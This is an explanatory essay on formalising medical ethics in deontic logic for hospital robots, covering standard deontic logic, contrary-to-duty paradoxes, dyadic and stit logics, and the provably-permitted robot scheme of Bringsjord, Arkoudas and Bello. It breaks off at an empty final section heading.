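# Formalising medical ethics in deontic logic for hospital robots and other autonomous agents

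## Medical duties and how logic writes them down

Deontic logic is a branch of logic that philosophers developed in the twentieth century to work out what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition. Since 2005 computer scientists have applied it, along with related rule languages, to medical ethics. They write a duty, such as respecting a patient's refusal, as a formula, and a program then checks the next action of a hospital robot or clinical software against it. Researchers across the field struggle with the many exceptions to medical rules and with disagreements between the ethical theories behind them.

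An invented case shows what such a formula has to contain. A robot doing the two o'clock medicine round on a night ward has an antibiotic tablet for a patient who is awake, understands what the tablet is for, and refuses it. The ward's standing instruction is that patients get their prescribed medicines on time. Most nurses would know not to give the tablet, and would ask for the reason, note the refusal and perhaps ring the doctor. The robot has only the instruction, which leaves out nearly everything that matters here.

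Someone has to settle who acts, since the duty to withhold the tablet may fall on the robot while the duty to talk things over falls on the nurse. The conditions need stating too: whether turning away counts as refusing, and whether a delirious patient can refuse at all. There has to be a time limit, because the robot could come back at half past two and offer the tablet again, but it can't go on like that until morning without telling anybody. And the exceptions belong in the rule. A first attempt might run:

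> When a patient refuses a dose, the robot must withhold it and tell the nurse in charge within ten minutes, unless a clinician has established that the patient lacks the capacity to decide.

The exception removes the robot's duty to withhold the tablet but does not permit the robot to give it. That would require another rule, which a hospital might well decide not to write.

People who write clinical guidelines already work from a similar list. The protocol *Evidence-based guidelines for physiotherapy management of patients with multiple myeloma* uses a template in which each recommendation states who must, should or may do what, to whom and when, with exceptions in an accompanying profile. "When" refers to the conditions, and the template has no slot for a deadline. The profile also has a heading for "intentional vagueness". A clinician can work with a deliberately vague recommendation,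 but before a program can use it, somebody has to set the threshold or have the program refer the question to a person.

### Where the duties come from

The best-known list of medical duties is the four principles, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). The article *The principle of respect for autonomy* summarises them as obligations. Respect for autonomy forbids controlling other people's choices and requires disclosing information and helping people understand it. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to inflict harm. Beneficence is the duty to prevent harm and do good, which includes weighing possible goods against possible harms. Justice concerns the fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Under this principle, Beauchamp and Childress propose an enforceable right to a decent minimum of health care.

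Beauchamp and Childress deliberately kept nonmaleficence separate from beneficence. The Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the same period, had treated "do no harm" as part of beneficence. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts their objection that duties not to injure people are distinct from duties to benefit them, and more stringent. For anyone formalising these duties, the difference in stringency is a claim about which duty takes priority.

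On the night ward, beneficence favours giving the antibiotic and autonomy favours withholding it. Nonmaleficence gives reasons for both, since an untreated infection does harm and so does forcing a tablet on someone. Beauchamp and Childress accept that their principles can conflict and that people must then balance them. In discussing risky virus experiments, *Gain-of-Function Research* points out that it is hard to say what would make one balance more principled than another.

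Philosophers call duties of this kind prima facie, meaning that each holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. W. D. Ross made the idea famous in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example of a parent who has promised to meet a friend for lunch but whose child starts to choke. The promise creates a real duty, but the duty to rush the child to hospital overrides it. Taking the child to hospital is therefore the parent's duty all things considered.

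General ethical theories underlie the principles. A utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone affected. Act utilitarians apply this test to each act separately, while rule utilitarians apply it to general rules, partly to avoid endorsing acts such as killing one patient for organs that would save several. A deontologist holds that the kind of act matters in itself, so killing or deceiving a patient can be wrong even when it would produce more total welfare. When a patient refuses the tablet, a utilitarian has to ask how ill the patient will become without it and how much distress overriding the refusal would cause, whereas many deontologists would treat the refusal as decisive.

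A hospital can apply different ethical theories to different decisions. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, suggest that overseers could use utilitarian principles to regulate painkiller dosage and deontological principles to regulate mercy killing. Sometimes the choice of theory does not change the verdict. In a chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas argue that an act-utilitarian method and a method based on prima facie duties give the same answer in the medical case they examine, though a single case is weak evidence that the methods would agree in others.

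Professional codes are closer to clinical practice. Under the World Medical Association's *International Code of Medical Ethics*, a physician must respect the patient's right to accept or refuse care freely. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, also defines the verbs it uses. In its *Good medical practice*, "you must" marks a legal or ethical duty that professionals have to meet or be able to justify not meeting. "You should" marks duties that may not apply in the situation, or that factors outside a professional's control may make impossible. The Council adds that the document "isn't a set of rules" and that professionals have to apply it with judgement, which makes it difficult to program as rules. Tatjana Kochetkova, in van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, would limit medical machines to cases that professional codes already cover. That limit is sensible, but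 somebody would still have to exercise the judgement beforehand and write down the result.

Statutes tend to state their exceptions more exactly. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions for adults in England and Wales, requires people to assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that they lack it. The formula's condition should therefore be a finding that somebody has made, not the robot's own guess about the patient's state of mind. The Act also forbids treating people as unable to decide merely because they decide unwisely, so "lacks capacity" must not follow from "refuses a useful antibiotic" alone.

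Clinical guidelines are weaker still. NICE, the body that issues guidelines for the health service in England, writes "offer" where the evidence of benefit is clear and strong and "consider" where the benefit is less certain. Its guideline recommendations give patients no legal right to the treatment, but it expects professionals to take them into account. *Flying blind?*, a review of guidelines on monitoring ten chronic diseases, classified 103 NICE recommendations and found 89 at the level of "should", 14 at "consider" and none at "must". One of the review's 60 German recommendations was worded too ambiguously to classify.

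A single operator for "obligatory" would erase the differences between these grades. McCusker, Santos, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance models can be extended to support computable clinical guidelines*, deal with this by replacing deontic logic's categories of obligatory, optional and impermissible with recommended, optional and discouraged, which they use to sort the contents of diabetes guidelines. The categories correspond, but "recommended" and "discouraged" are weaker than "obligatory" and "impermissible". A doctor may decline a recommendation for good reason, so a robot that treated it as an obligation would be stricter than the guideline.

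### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the simplest logic of duty, and later ones are usually compared with it. Letters such as p and q stand for sentences that are true or false, such as "the patient gets the tablet". The words *not*, *and*, *or* and *implies* combine them. Here, "p implies q" is false only when p is true and q is false. It is true in every other case, even if p and q are unrelated.

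To this SDL adds one operator, Ob(p), for "it is obligatory that p". Permission and prohibition follow by definition:

- Pe(p) means not Ob(not p): p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory.
- Fo(p) means Ob(not p): p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

These definitions are much older than the symbols. Leibniz stated them explicitly, and versions go back to William of Ockham in the fourteenth century.

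Ob is defined using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. A world is ideal relative to the actual one if everything obligatory in the actual world holds there. Ob(p) is true when p holds in all the ideal worlds, Pe(p) when p holds in at least one, and Fo(p) when p holds in none. Suppose there are just two ideal worlds for the night ward. The nurse hears about the refusal in both, by pager in one and face to face in the other. Then telling the nurse is obligatory, and either way of doing it is permitted but not obligatory. SDL's only assumption about the ideal worlds is that there is always at least one.

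The same logic has a purely symbolic form, with three axiom schemas and two rules of inference. A schema is a pattern in which any formulas can replace p and q.

1. *Tautologies.* Every formula that is true by its form alone, such as "p or not p", is an axiom.
2. *Distribution.* Ob(p implies q) implies (Ob(p) implies Ob(q)).
3. *No conflict.* Ob(p) implies not Ob(not p).

The first rule of inference is modus ponens, which lets us infer q from p and "p implies q". The second is necessitation, which lets us infer Ob(p) if p is a theorem, meaning that it can be proved without premises about the world. Bringsjord and colleagues warn against misreading necessitation. It does not let us infer "the tablet ought to be late" from "the tablet is late", because the lateness of a tablet is a fact about one ward, not a theorem. Necessitation also makes every tautology obligatory, an odd result that logicians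 mostly accept because the system is convenient.

It takes two lines to show that Ob(p) and Ob(not p) cannot both hold:

1. Assume Ob(p). By the no-conflict axiom and modus ponens, not Ob(not p).
2. Assume also Ob(not p). This contradicts line 1.

Both p and its opposite would have to hold in every ideal world. This is impossible because there is at least one ideal world, and no world contains a contradiction.

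This small result causes a great deal of trouble for medical ethics. Let t be "the patient gets the tablet". Someone who encodes beneficence as Ob(t) and autonomy as Ob(not t) has written an inconsistent rule set, and in classical logic anything at all follows from a contradiction. Dropping the no-conflict axiom does not help. The formula "p implies (not p implies q)" is a tautology, so necessitation puts Ob in front of it, and two uses of distribution turn it into

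Ob(p) implies (Ob(not p) implies Ob(q)).

Since q can be any sentence, a single conflict over a tablet would make everything obligatory, including flooding the ward. SDL cannot express that one duty outweighs another. Its defenders can fairly reply that Ob was meant only for duties all things considered, but then someone has to weigh autonomy against beneficence before writing a formula, or do so in a different logic.

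SDL also cannot specify which person or machine acts. Ob(not t) means that the patient ought not to get the tablet, whoever brings it, and nothing in the notation marks a deadline. Of the four things that the night-ward rule had to settle, SDL can express only the conditions and the exceptions. Later logics of action added a way to specify the agent.

### Two ways to write a conditional duty

Take the sentence "if the patient refuses the tablet, the robot must withhold it", with r for the refusal and w for the withholding. There are two natural translations:

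- Ob(r implies w)
- r implies Ob(w)

The formulas "r implies Ob(w)" and Ob(r implies w) have different consequences once the patient has refused. From "r implies Ob(w)" and the fact r, modus ponens gives Ob(w), so the robot has a duty to withhold the tablet. Ob(w) does not follow from Ob(r implies w) and r, because what happens in the actual world does not constrain what happens in ideal worlds. Suppose the patient refuses in the actual world, but in the only ideal world the patient accepts the tablet and the robot hands it over. In that ideal world r is false, so "r implies w" is true there, and Ob(r implies w) holds. But the robot does not withhold the tablet in that world, so Ob(w) is false.

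By the distribution axiom, Ob(r implies w) and Ob(r) together yield Ob(w). But Ob(r) means that the patient *ought* to refuse, and a robot needs a rule that applies when the patient has in fact refused. For this reason, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, prefer to put the operator in the conclusion, as in r implies Ob(w). Their preference seems right for a machine that has to act on facts.

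The drawback is that "p implies q" is true whenever p is false. On a night when the patient accepts the tablet, "r implies Ob(w)" is true, but so is "r implies Ob(the robot doubles the dose)". The second formula is true only because r is false. It does no harm while nobody refuses, but no one would accept it as one of the ward's rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is almost universally agreed that combining Ob with this kind of "implies" cannot capture every conditional duty, especially the duties that arise when someone has already broken another duty.

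Exceptions fit into the condition. If e stands for "a clinician has established that the patient lacks capacity", the rule becomes

(r and not e) implies Ob(w).

To derive Ob(w), a program now needs two facts, the refusal and the absence of any finding of incapacity. An empty field in the patient's record does not by itself establish the second, because in ordinary logic "not e" must be a premise or follow from premises. Someone must therefore add a convention, for example that the record is complete, so that no entry means no finding. A presumption of capacity like the one in the Mental Capacity Act requires such a convention. Without it, the robot could hear a clear refusal and still be unable to prove that it has a duty to respect it.

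### What a machine can prove

Two kinds of program do the checking. A theorem prover takes a set of premises and a conclusion and searches for a proof, a chain of steps that the axioms and rules allow. Many provers add the denial of the conclusion to the premises and look for a contradiction. A model finder searches for a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If it finds one, no proof can exist. For Ob(r implies w), it would return a counter-model like the situation with the accepting patient in the ideal world. Bringsjord and colleagues name Vampire as a useful prover and Paradox as a useful model finder. Furbach and colleagues translate SDL into a description logic, a formal language for classes and relations, so that the existing prover Hyper can handle it.

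They use Hyper to check the norms themselves as well as to reach verdicts. It can test whether a set of norms is consistent, which is hard to judge by eye when the set is large. It can also test whether a proposed norm is new. The user adds the *denial* of the norm to the existing set, and if the result is inconsistent, the norm already followed from the existing ones. Both tests could help a hospital that revises its medicines policy every year.

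Bringsjord and colleagues propose that robots should perform only actions that a program can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. The premises of such a proof are the formulas of the ethical code, general truths about things like time and medication, and local facts such as the floor plan. They want the proofs in a style that people can follow, because people have to oversee the results. They also want robots to carry out their obligatory actions as far as conflicts allow. Otherwise a robot could meet the first requirement by doing nothing while patients went without pain relief.

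For a given action a, the search can end with a proof of Pe(a), a proof of Fo(a), or neither. It is a theorem of SDL that every action is obligatory, optional or forbidden, but the theorem does not determine which applies to a. If the code does not cover an action, neither proof exists, and in the scheme of Bringsjord and colleagues the robot then stops and people decide. "Provably permitted" is thus a much stricter standard than "not provably forbidden". From prohibitions alone, one can prove that the robot may refrain from the forbidden actions, but not that it may hand anyone a glass of water. The code's writers have to add permissions or a blanket rule that whatever the code does not forbid is permitted, but a blanket rule would also permit dangerous actions that nobody thought to forbid.

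A proof of Pe(a) shows that a is permitted if the premises are true. If the robot's speech software turns "no" into "now", the fact r never reaches the prover, and a valid proof may still lead the robot to offer the tablet the patient refused. A valid proof can also give the wrong answer if the hospital has encoded the wrong rule. From an inconsistent code, a prover can derive both that every action is permitted and that every action is forbidden, so its answer depends on which question it is given. The consistency test therefore has to come before any proof about what the robot may do.

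Bringsjord and colleagues argue that proof is a better ground for trust than testing, since software can pass every trial and fail the next time. Trials do have this limit, but a hospital that adopted the method would still need them, because people can find out whether the formulas describe the ward correctly only by watching what happens there.

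## From ideal worlds to agents who act, 1951 to 2004

SDL is a tidied-up version of a system that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in *Deontic Logic* (1951). His system takes permission rather than obligation as the basic notion and applies it to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, whereas SDL's operators apply to sentences. Von Wright assumed that for any act, either the act or its omission is permitted, which means that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. He argued that people would reject any other use of the words. The assumption survives as SDL's no-conflict axiom, which makes it impossible to write down autonomy and beneficence side by side.

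Von Wright wanted a mechanical test for logical truth. A nurse can both sedate a patient and monitor the patient's breathing, do either one alone, or do neither. Each of these four combinations is permitted or not, which makes sixteen patterns, and the assumption about permission rules out the one in which nothing is permitted. A formula about the two acts passes von Wright's test if it is true in all fifteen remaining patterns.

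The system seemed able to express conditional duties too. For von Wright, doing one act commits us to another if "the first implies the second" is obligatory, so sedating a patient commits a nurse to monitoring if Ob(sedate implies monitor). This definition soon ran into trouble. Von Wright (1967), in *Deontic Logics*, lists it among several theorems that look wrong:

- Ob(p) implies Ob(p or q). If the nurse ought to give the insulin, the nurse ought to give it or throw it away. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out this oddity in 1941, and logicians call it Ross's paradox.
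- Fo(p) implies Fo(p and q). If an overdose is forbidden, so is an overdose followed by the antidote.
- Fo(p) implies Ob(p implies q). If sedating this patient is forbidden, a nurse who does it anyway is committed to monitoring the patient, and equally to switching the monitor off. The forbidden act happens in no ideal world, so "p implies q" is true in all of them whatever q is.

A common defence of the insulin theorem is that it does no harm, because the nurse still has to give the insulin and nothing permits throwing it away. That defence is reasonable for a program that checks every duty. But a program that scored a robot by the number of duties it had met would give the robot credit for emptying the syringe into the sink.

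Drug charts raise a similar problem about permission. "You may give paracetamol or ibuprofen" normally permits each of them, but in SDL Pe(p or q) is true even if only one is permitted. Adding the missing inference, from Pe(p or q) to Pe(q), creates a worse problem. Ob(p) implies Ob(p or q), which implies Pe(p or q), which would now imply Pe(q) for any q, so a duty to give paracetamol would permit a lethal injection. Whoever encodes the chart should instead write two separate permissions.

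### The surgeon who does not operate

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a more damaging case, about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. Bringsjord and colleagues set the same problem in a hospital. Let s be "Jones performs the lifesaving operation" and t "Jones tells the patient that the operation will happen".

1. Ob(s). Jones ought to operate.
2. Ob(s implies t). It ought to be that if Jones operates, Jones tells the patient so.
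3. not s implies Ob(not t). If Jones does not operate, Jones ought not to tell the patient so.
4. not s. Jones does not operate.

Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that this has happened in some hospital. In SDL it is impossible:

5. Ob(s) implies Ob(t), from line 2 by the distribution axiom.
6. Ob(t), from lines 1 and 5 by modus ponens.
7. Ob(not t), from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
8. not Ob(not t), from line 6 by the no-conflict axiom. This contradicts line 7.

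Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises because someone has broken another duty. The rules are consistent without line 4, so a hospital could test them, find no contradiction, and still have one appear later when Jones goes home without operating. A prover could then derive anything about any patient. The test therefore has to cover the breaches that staff might commit as well as the rules.

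Bringsjord and colleagues see a real gap in their own method, because its requirements for robots make no provision for situations where something has already gone wrong. Such situations will arise even if the robots never fail, since some of the people working with them will.

In Chisholm's set, Ob is in front of one whole conditional but in the conclusion of the other. An obvious repair is to write both conditionals the same way.

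| Translation | If Jones operates | If Jones does not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as above | Ob(s implies t) | not s implies Ob(not t) | Contradiction |
| Ob in front of both | Ob(s implies t) | Ob(not s implies not t) | The rule for not operating already follows from Ob(s) |
| Ob in both conclusions | s implies Ob(t) | not s implies Ob(not t) | The rule for operating already follows from "not s" |

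A rule that follows from the others adds nothing to them. With Ob in front of both, Ob(not s implies t) follows from Ob(s) just as easily, so the rules also imply the opposite advice for a surgeon who fails to operate. Furbach and colleagues tested a parallel example about theft and punishment with the prover Hyper, which confirmed that the mixed version is contradictory and that each of the others has a redundant rule.

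They prefer to put Ob in the conclusions, and in the surgical case this produces the right instruction for tonight, Ob(not t). Combined with Ob(s), however, it also produces Ob(s and not t), which means Jones ought to operate without telling the patient. Nobody wrote that rule, and the second sentence was meant to prevent it.

### Duties with the condition built in

Von Wright had proposed a different kind of repair, dyadic deontic logic, in 1956, in answer to the philosopher Arthur Prior's criticism of his account of commitment. Its operator has two places, Ob(q given p), read as "given p, it is obligatory that q". The operator is a single unit, like a conditional probability, and cannot be broken down into Ob and "implies".

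Bengt Hansson gave the operator a meaning in 1969 by ranking possible worlds from better to worse. Ob(q given p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. Plain Ob(q) is true if q holds in the best worlds of all. For Jones, a sensible ranking might be:

1. Jones tells the patient and operates.
2. Jones operates without telling the patient.
3. Jones does not operate and says nothing.
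4. Jones tells the patient to expect an operation and does not operate.

Jones operates in the best world, so Ob(s) is true. In the best world with an operation, Jones tells the patient, so Ob(t given s) is true. In the best world without one, Jones says nothing, so Ob(not t given not s) is true. No contradiction follows if Jones does not operate in the actual world. The rules are also independent. Swapping the bottom two worlds makes Ob(not t given not s) false without changing the other duties.

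It is less clear what the patient should be told tonight. Ob(t) is still true, because it depends only on the best world, and a robot that acted on it would announce an operation that is not going to happen. To get Ob(not t) we would need *factual detachment*, the step from p and Ob(q given p) to Ob(q). Hansson's ranking allows *deontic detachment*, the step from Ob(p) and Ob(q given p) to Ob(q), but not factual detachment, and allowing both without limit brings the contradiction back. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, conclude that logicians have proposed two quite different conditional operators, each capturing only part of what obligation is.

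Factual detachment can produce objectionable duties, even though it seems to be what a robot needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with James Forrester's 1984 case, in which Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he is going to kill her. It hardly follows from Doe's plans that he has a duty to kill her gently. Similarly, a nurse who is going to steal morphine from a ward ought at least to steal from the spare stock, but factual detachment would turn the nurse's intention into a duty to steal.

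One compromise detaches the duty only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. At noon Jones can still operate, so Ob(s) and Ob(t) hold. By midnight he no longer can, so the worlds with an operation drop out of the ranking. In the best remaining world Jones says nothing, so the robot derives Ob(not t). This seems to me the most usable version for a hospital, though somebody has to define when an omission becomes final. Ob(s) also disappears at midnight, so the hospital would need a separate record that Jones broke it.

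Logicians have never settled on one solution to the contrary-to-duty paradox. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposals by whether they change the operator, the connective, or the treatment of agents or time. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) discusses another system, from 1996.

Dyadic permission also turned out to be ambiguous. In a 1967 paper, von Wright distinguished four meanings of "p is permitted given q". For example, "morphine is permitted given severe pain" could mean that in every case of severe pain, every way of giving morphine is permitted, including a fatal dose. It could also mean that in every case some way of giving it is permitted, that in some cases every way is, or that in some cases some way is. A prescriber almost certainly means that some way is permitted in every case, so the robot needs further rules to determine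 which way.

### One ventilator and two patients

Duties can also clash when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose Ahmed and Beth each need a ventilator and the hospital has only one free. Let a be "Ahmed gets the ventilator" and b be "Beth gets the ventilator". a and b don't contradict each other logically, and they conflict only because equipment is short. But SDL lets us combine the duties Ob(a) and Ob(b) into Ob(a and b), which is called aggregation. If we also accept that "ought" implies "can", then "a and b" has to be possible, and it isn't. Without that principle, the two duties are consistent in SDL, but together they require the staff to do the impossible.

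A conflict of duties is a dilemma if neither duty overrides the other. The conflict between the lunch promise and the choking child is not a dilemma, but the one between Ahmed's and Beth's claims may be. Someone who believes that both patients have a full claim to the ventilator cannot express this in SDL, because the formulas will be inconsistent unless they leave out one patient's claim.

Some logicians respond by weakening the axioms. They can drop aggregation, so that Ob(a) and Ob(b) no longer imply Ob(a and b). They can restrict the rule that whatever follows from an obligatory thing is also obligatory. Or they can adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Each change stops the conflict from spreading, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that each gives up too much. Suppose a robot has conflicting duties about one patient's tablet.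 It also ought to visit bed 4, and it ought to be that if it visits bed 4 it takes the chart. We would expect to be able to infer that it ought to take the chart, but the weakened logics no longer allow this. Adaptive logics try to avoid this loss by suspending the usual rules only for the duties that conflict.

Others rank the duties. Goble (2004), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II*, ranks worlds separately by each normative standard and allows the standards themselves to be ranked. This distinguishes what ought to be by at least one standard from what ought to be by all of them. A ranking resolves conflicts in which one duty is plainly weightier, but not ties. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, reports a further worry that if a stronger duty can cancel a weaker one, it may become impossible to tell whether an agent broke the weaker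 duty or had permission to ignore it, which a hospital investigating a death would want to know.

The remaining approach, which goes back to work by Bas van Fraassen in 1973, leaves the list of duties unchanged and reasons from its *maximal consistent subsets*. Each of these is a group of duties that an agent can fulfil together, but not if any other duty from the list is added. Let k be "both families get an explanation". The duties are a, b and k, and with one ventilator the maximal subsets are {a, k} and {b, k}. A cautious logic counts something as obligatory if it follows from every maximal subset. This makes k and "a or b" obligatory, so both families must get an explanation and one of the two patients must get the ventilator. A bold logic requires only that it follow from at least one maximal subset, which makes a obligatory and b obligatory, but never "a and b".

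The cautious result is useful for a robot because it forbids leaving the ventilator in the cupboard but leaves the choice between the patients to people. The method also keeps inferences that a logic without aggregation loses. Suppose that a patient ought to have surgery or radiotherapy, and ought not to have surgery. The obvious conclusion is that the patient ought to have radiotherapy, but reaching it requires combining the two duties. They are consistent, so some maximal subset contains both. If no other duty interferes, every maximal subset contains both, and the conclusion follows even in the cautious logic.

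### From what ought to be to what an agent ought to do

None of these repairs adds what SDL lacks, a way to say whose duty it is. To bring agents in, logicians added an operator for "the agent sees to it that". Write [R: p] for "the robot sees to it that p", and let t be "the patient gets the tablet". Some differences that SDL blurs then become visible:

- Ob(not [R: t]) means that the robot must not give the tablet. A nurse may still give it.
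- Ob([R: not t]) means that the robot must make sure that the patient does not get the tablet from anyone. It might have to lock the cupboard.

Most wards would want the weaker rule when a patient refuses. If a programmer wrote the stronger one by accident, the robot would obstruct the nurses.

These formulas rely on an idea that philosophers credit to Alexius Meinong and Chisholm, that an agent ought to do something exactly when it ought to be that the agent does it. The American philosopher John Horty attacked this idea in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) with a gambling case. An agent has $5 and can either keep it or gamble it, ending up with $10 or nothing. In the best world the agent gambles and wins, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. But the case gives no reason to conclude that the agent ought to gamble.

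Many medical choices are like this. Suppose an operation leads either to full recovery, worth 10, or to death, worth 0, while tablets reliably lead to partial recovery, worth 6. The best world contains a successful operation, so by the same reasoning the surgeon ought to operate, however bad the odds. Some critics reply that other ways of interpreting Ob avoid Horty's result, or that similar puzzles arise where no agent is involved. Either way, a robot should not choose an action just because it could lead to the best possible outcome.

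### Horty's account of choice

Stit ("sees to it that") logic represents time as a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's available actions partition the histories that run through that moment, so that each history belongs to exactly one group. By acting, the agent picks a group and rules out every history outside it. Chance and other agents determine which history inside the group comes about. The agent *sees to it that p* if p holds in every history in the chosen group.

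Horty gives each history a number for its value, the same for all agents. The definition of duty then takes four steps:

1. A *state* is one combination of choices by all the other agents.
2. Action K is at least as good as action L if, in every state, the worst history that K leaves open is worth no less than the best history that L leaves open.
3. K *dominates* L if K is at least as good as L and L is not at least as good as K. An action is *optimal* if no other action dominates it.
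4. The agent ought to see to it that p if p holds in every history of every optimal action.

In this example, a patient's blood pressure is falling, and the robot can alert the nurse now or wait for the next reading. At the same moment, the nurse is deciding whether to stay on the ward or go next door. Each combination of choices leaves two histories open, depending on how the patient's body responds. The numbers are the values of these histories.

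| | Nurse stays | Nurse goes next door |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alerts | 9 or 8 | 6 or 5 |
| Robot waits | 8 or 4 | 5 or 2 |

If the nurse stays, the worst result of alerting is 8 and the best result of waiting is also 8. If the nurse goes, both are 5. Alerting is therefore at least as good as waiting in both states, but waiting is not at least as good as alerting, since with the nurse present waiting can end at 4 and alerting can reach 9. So alerting dominates waiting and is the only optimal action, and the robot ought to see to it that the nurse gets an alert. The definition compares results only within the same state, because the robot does not control where the nurse goes. It therefore never compares the 8 that waiting can reach with the nurse present to the 5 that alerting can yield with the nurse away.

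If the patient ends up in intensive care in the history worth 5, the robot has no duty to see to it that the patient stays out, because none of its actions can guarantee that. In this logic, a robot has a duty to see to something only if one of its actions can guarantee it.

Dominance is a demanding test. If the 8 for waiting were a 9, alerting would no longer dominate, because the best result of waiting would exceed the worst result of alerting in the same column. The duty to alert would disappear even if that outcome had a one-in-a-million chance, since the definition does not include probability. Likewise, neither the operation nor the tablets dominates, so both are optimal, and the surgeon ought only to see to it that the patient gets one treatment or the other. That is the right answer to the gambling case, but it would be the same if the operation failed only once in ten thousand times.

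The definition also leaves out what the agent knows. Suppose a robot has two unlabelled syringes, one containing the right drug and the other a harmful drug. Picking the right syringe dominates, so the robot has a duty to pick it, even though it cannot tell which syringe that is. Horty and others later added knowledge to the logic to deal with such cases.

Horty's logic handles Chisholm's surgeon better because it has a conditional "ought" that compares only the histories in which the condition holds. Suppose the four possible courses of action have values of 9 for telling and operating, 7 for operating unannounced, 5 for doing neither and 2 for telling without operating. Jones ought to operate and ought to tell the patient. Given that there is no operation, only the last two options are compared, so Jones ought not to tell. These obligations remain consistent while Jones is choosing not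 to operate. Shea-Blymyer finds the limit of the method in a similar example about a cottage fence. Once a breach is settled, every action guarantees it, including the optimal ones, so the logic implies that the agent ought to see to the breach, which contradicts the original duty. The logic therefore cannot express a duty that nobody can fulfil any longer.

It also cannot express a true dilemma. If giving the ventilator to Ahmed and giving it to Beth are both optimal, the only duty is to give it to one of them. This matches the cautious result from the maximal subsets, and the formulas again omit Ahmed's and Beth's individual claims.

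### What Murakami proved

Horty had defined when formulas of this logic are true, but a theorem prover also needs axioms and rules for deriving them. The logician Yuko Murakami supplied these in 2004 for a simplified version with a single moment of choice. Her system has operators for what holds in all possible worlds, what each agent sees to and what each agent ought to see to, with axioms that connect them. An important axiom, the *independence of agents*, states that any combination of the agents' choices is possible. This is a strong assumption for a hospital. Two robots cannot both take the last ampoule of a drug, so "takes the ampoule" cannot be an available choice for each of them. The programmer would have to describe the choice as "tries to take the ampoule" instead.

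Murakami proved that the axioms are complete, meaning that every formula true in all models of the logic has a proof. She also proved that the logic is decidable, which means a program can always determine in a finite number of steps whether a formula is a theorem, though this may take a long time. She did this by showing that any formula without a proof has a finite counter-model, which a program could in principle find by searching.

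According to Murakami's *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (2007), the proof also shows that these models need no values other than 0 and 1. The numbers in the blood-pressure example determine which action is optimal on that ward, but the general laws of the logic would be the same if every history were simply good or bad, or if each agent had its own values. So despite the logic's name, its users need not be utilitarians. A deontologist could give 1 to the histories in which no one deceives a patient and 0 to the rest. Van Berkel and Lyon later went further with a temporal stit logic whose completeness proof uses no utilitarian values.

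Murakami (2004), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, found no essential difference between this version of Horty's proposal and SDL, because the new "ought" still obeys the distribution axiom and necessitation. Ross's paradox therefore also applies to what agents ought to do. If the robot ought to see to it that the patient gets insulin, it ought to see to it that the patient gets the insulin or the insulin goes in the bin. She recommended a stricter notion of agency, in which an agent sees to something only if it might have turned out otherwise. By 2007 she had found that this was not enough, since a stronger form of the paradox returns once we add that agents must be able to do what they ought to do.

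The logic does add a place in each formula for the agent who has the duty. That was reason enough for Bringsjord and colleagues to choose it for their hospital robots.

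## The intensive-care robots and their four ethical codes, 2005 to 2015

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, then at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, had Murakami's axioms running on a computer within about a year. Their example is an intensive-care unit with two robots on the night shift. They presented it at a symposium in 2005 and at greater length in their 2006 article, and other researchers have since retold and rerun it.

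The example applies their rule that every act of a robot must be provably permitted. *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord, 2006), a set of slides for a talk, divides the work into four steps. First, human overseers select an ethical theory, principles and rules. Someone then formalises the selection in a deontic logic, and programmers mechanise that logic. Finally, every action needs a proof. The slides call logic "our only hope", but the article is more careful, since its authors see no other approach that would work but do not rule one out.

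### What people have to write down

Before a robot can prove anything, Bringsjord and colleagues need four things in place:

1. *An ethical code.* People state it in English and then translate it into formulas. For a hospital, the code has to classify each relevant procedure as permitted, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.
2. *An ethics-free ontology.* This is the vocabulary that the code presupposes, with words for times, events, actions and agents, and for classes such as patients, medications and surgical procedures. It comes with general truths, for example that if one dose is later than a second and the second is later than a third, the first is later than the third.
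3. *Facts about the hospital*, such as its floor plan.
4. *An interactive prover.* The people who take over when the robot has no verdict need a system in which they can send questions to theorem provers and model finders and build the answers into their own reasoning.

An ontology free of ethics has the advantage that two hospitals with different codes could share it. But ethics is hard to keep out of a medical ontology. "Patient" and "medication" are neutral enough, but a code will soon need terms like "futile treatment" or "unbearable pain", and whoever defines those terms makes part of the ethical decision.

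The limits of what a program can prove give a better reason for involving people than the one in Bringsjord's slides, that machines are "such dim reasoners". Murakami's logic is decidable, so if a program finishes its search without a verdict on an act, the ethical code has a gap that a better prover could not fill. With the ontology's classes and arithmetic added, the language is rich enough that a program may search forever for a proof that does not exist, so someone has to decide when to stop it.

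### The ward, the codes and the outcomes

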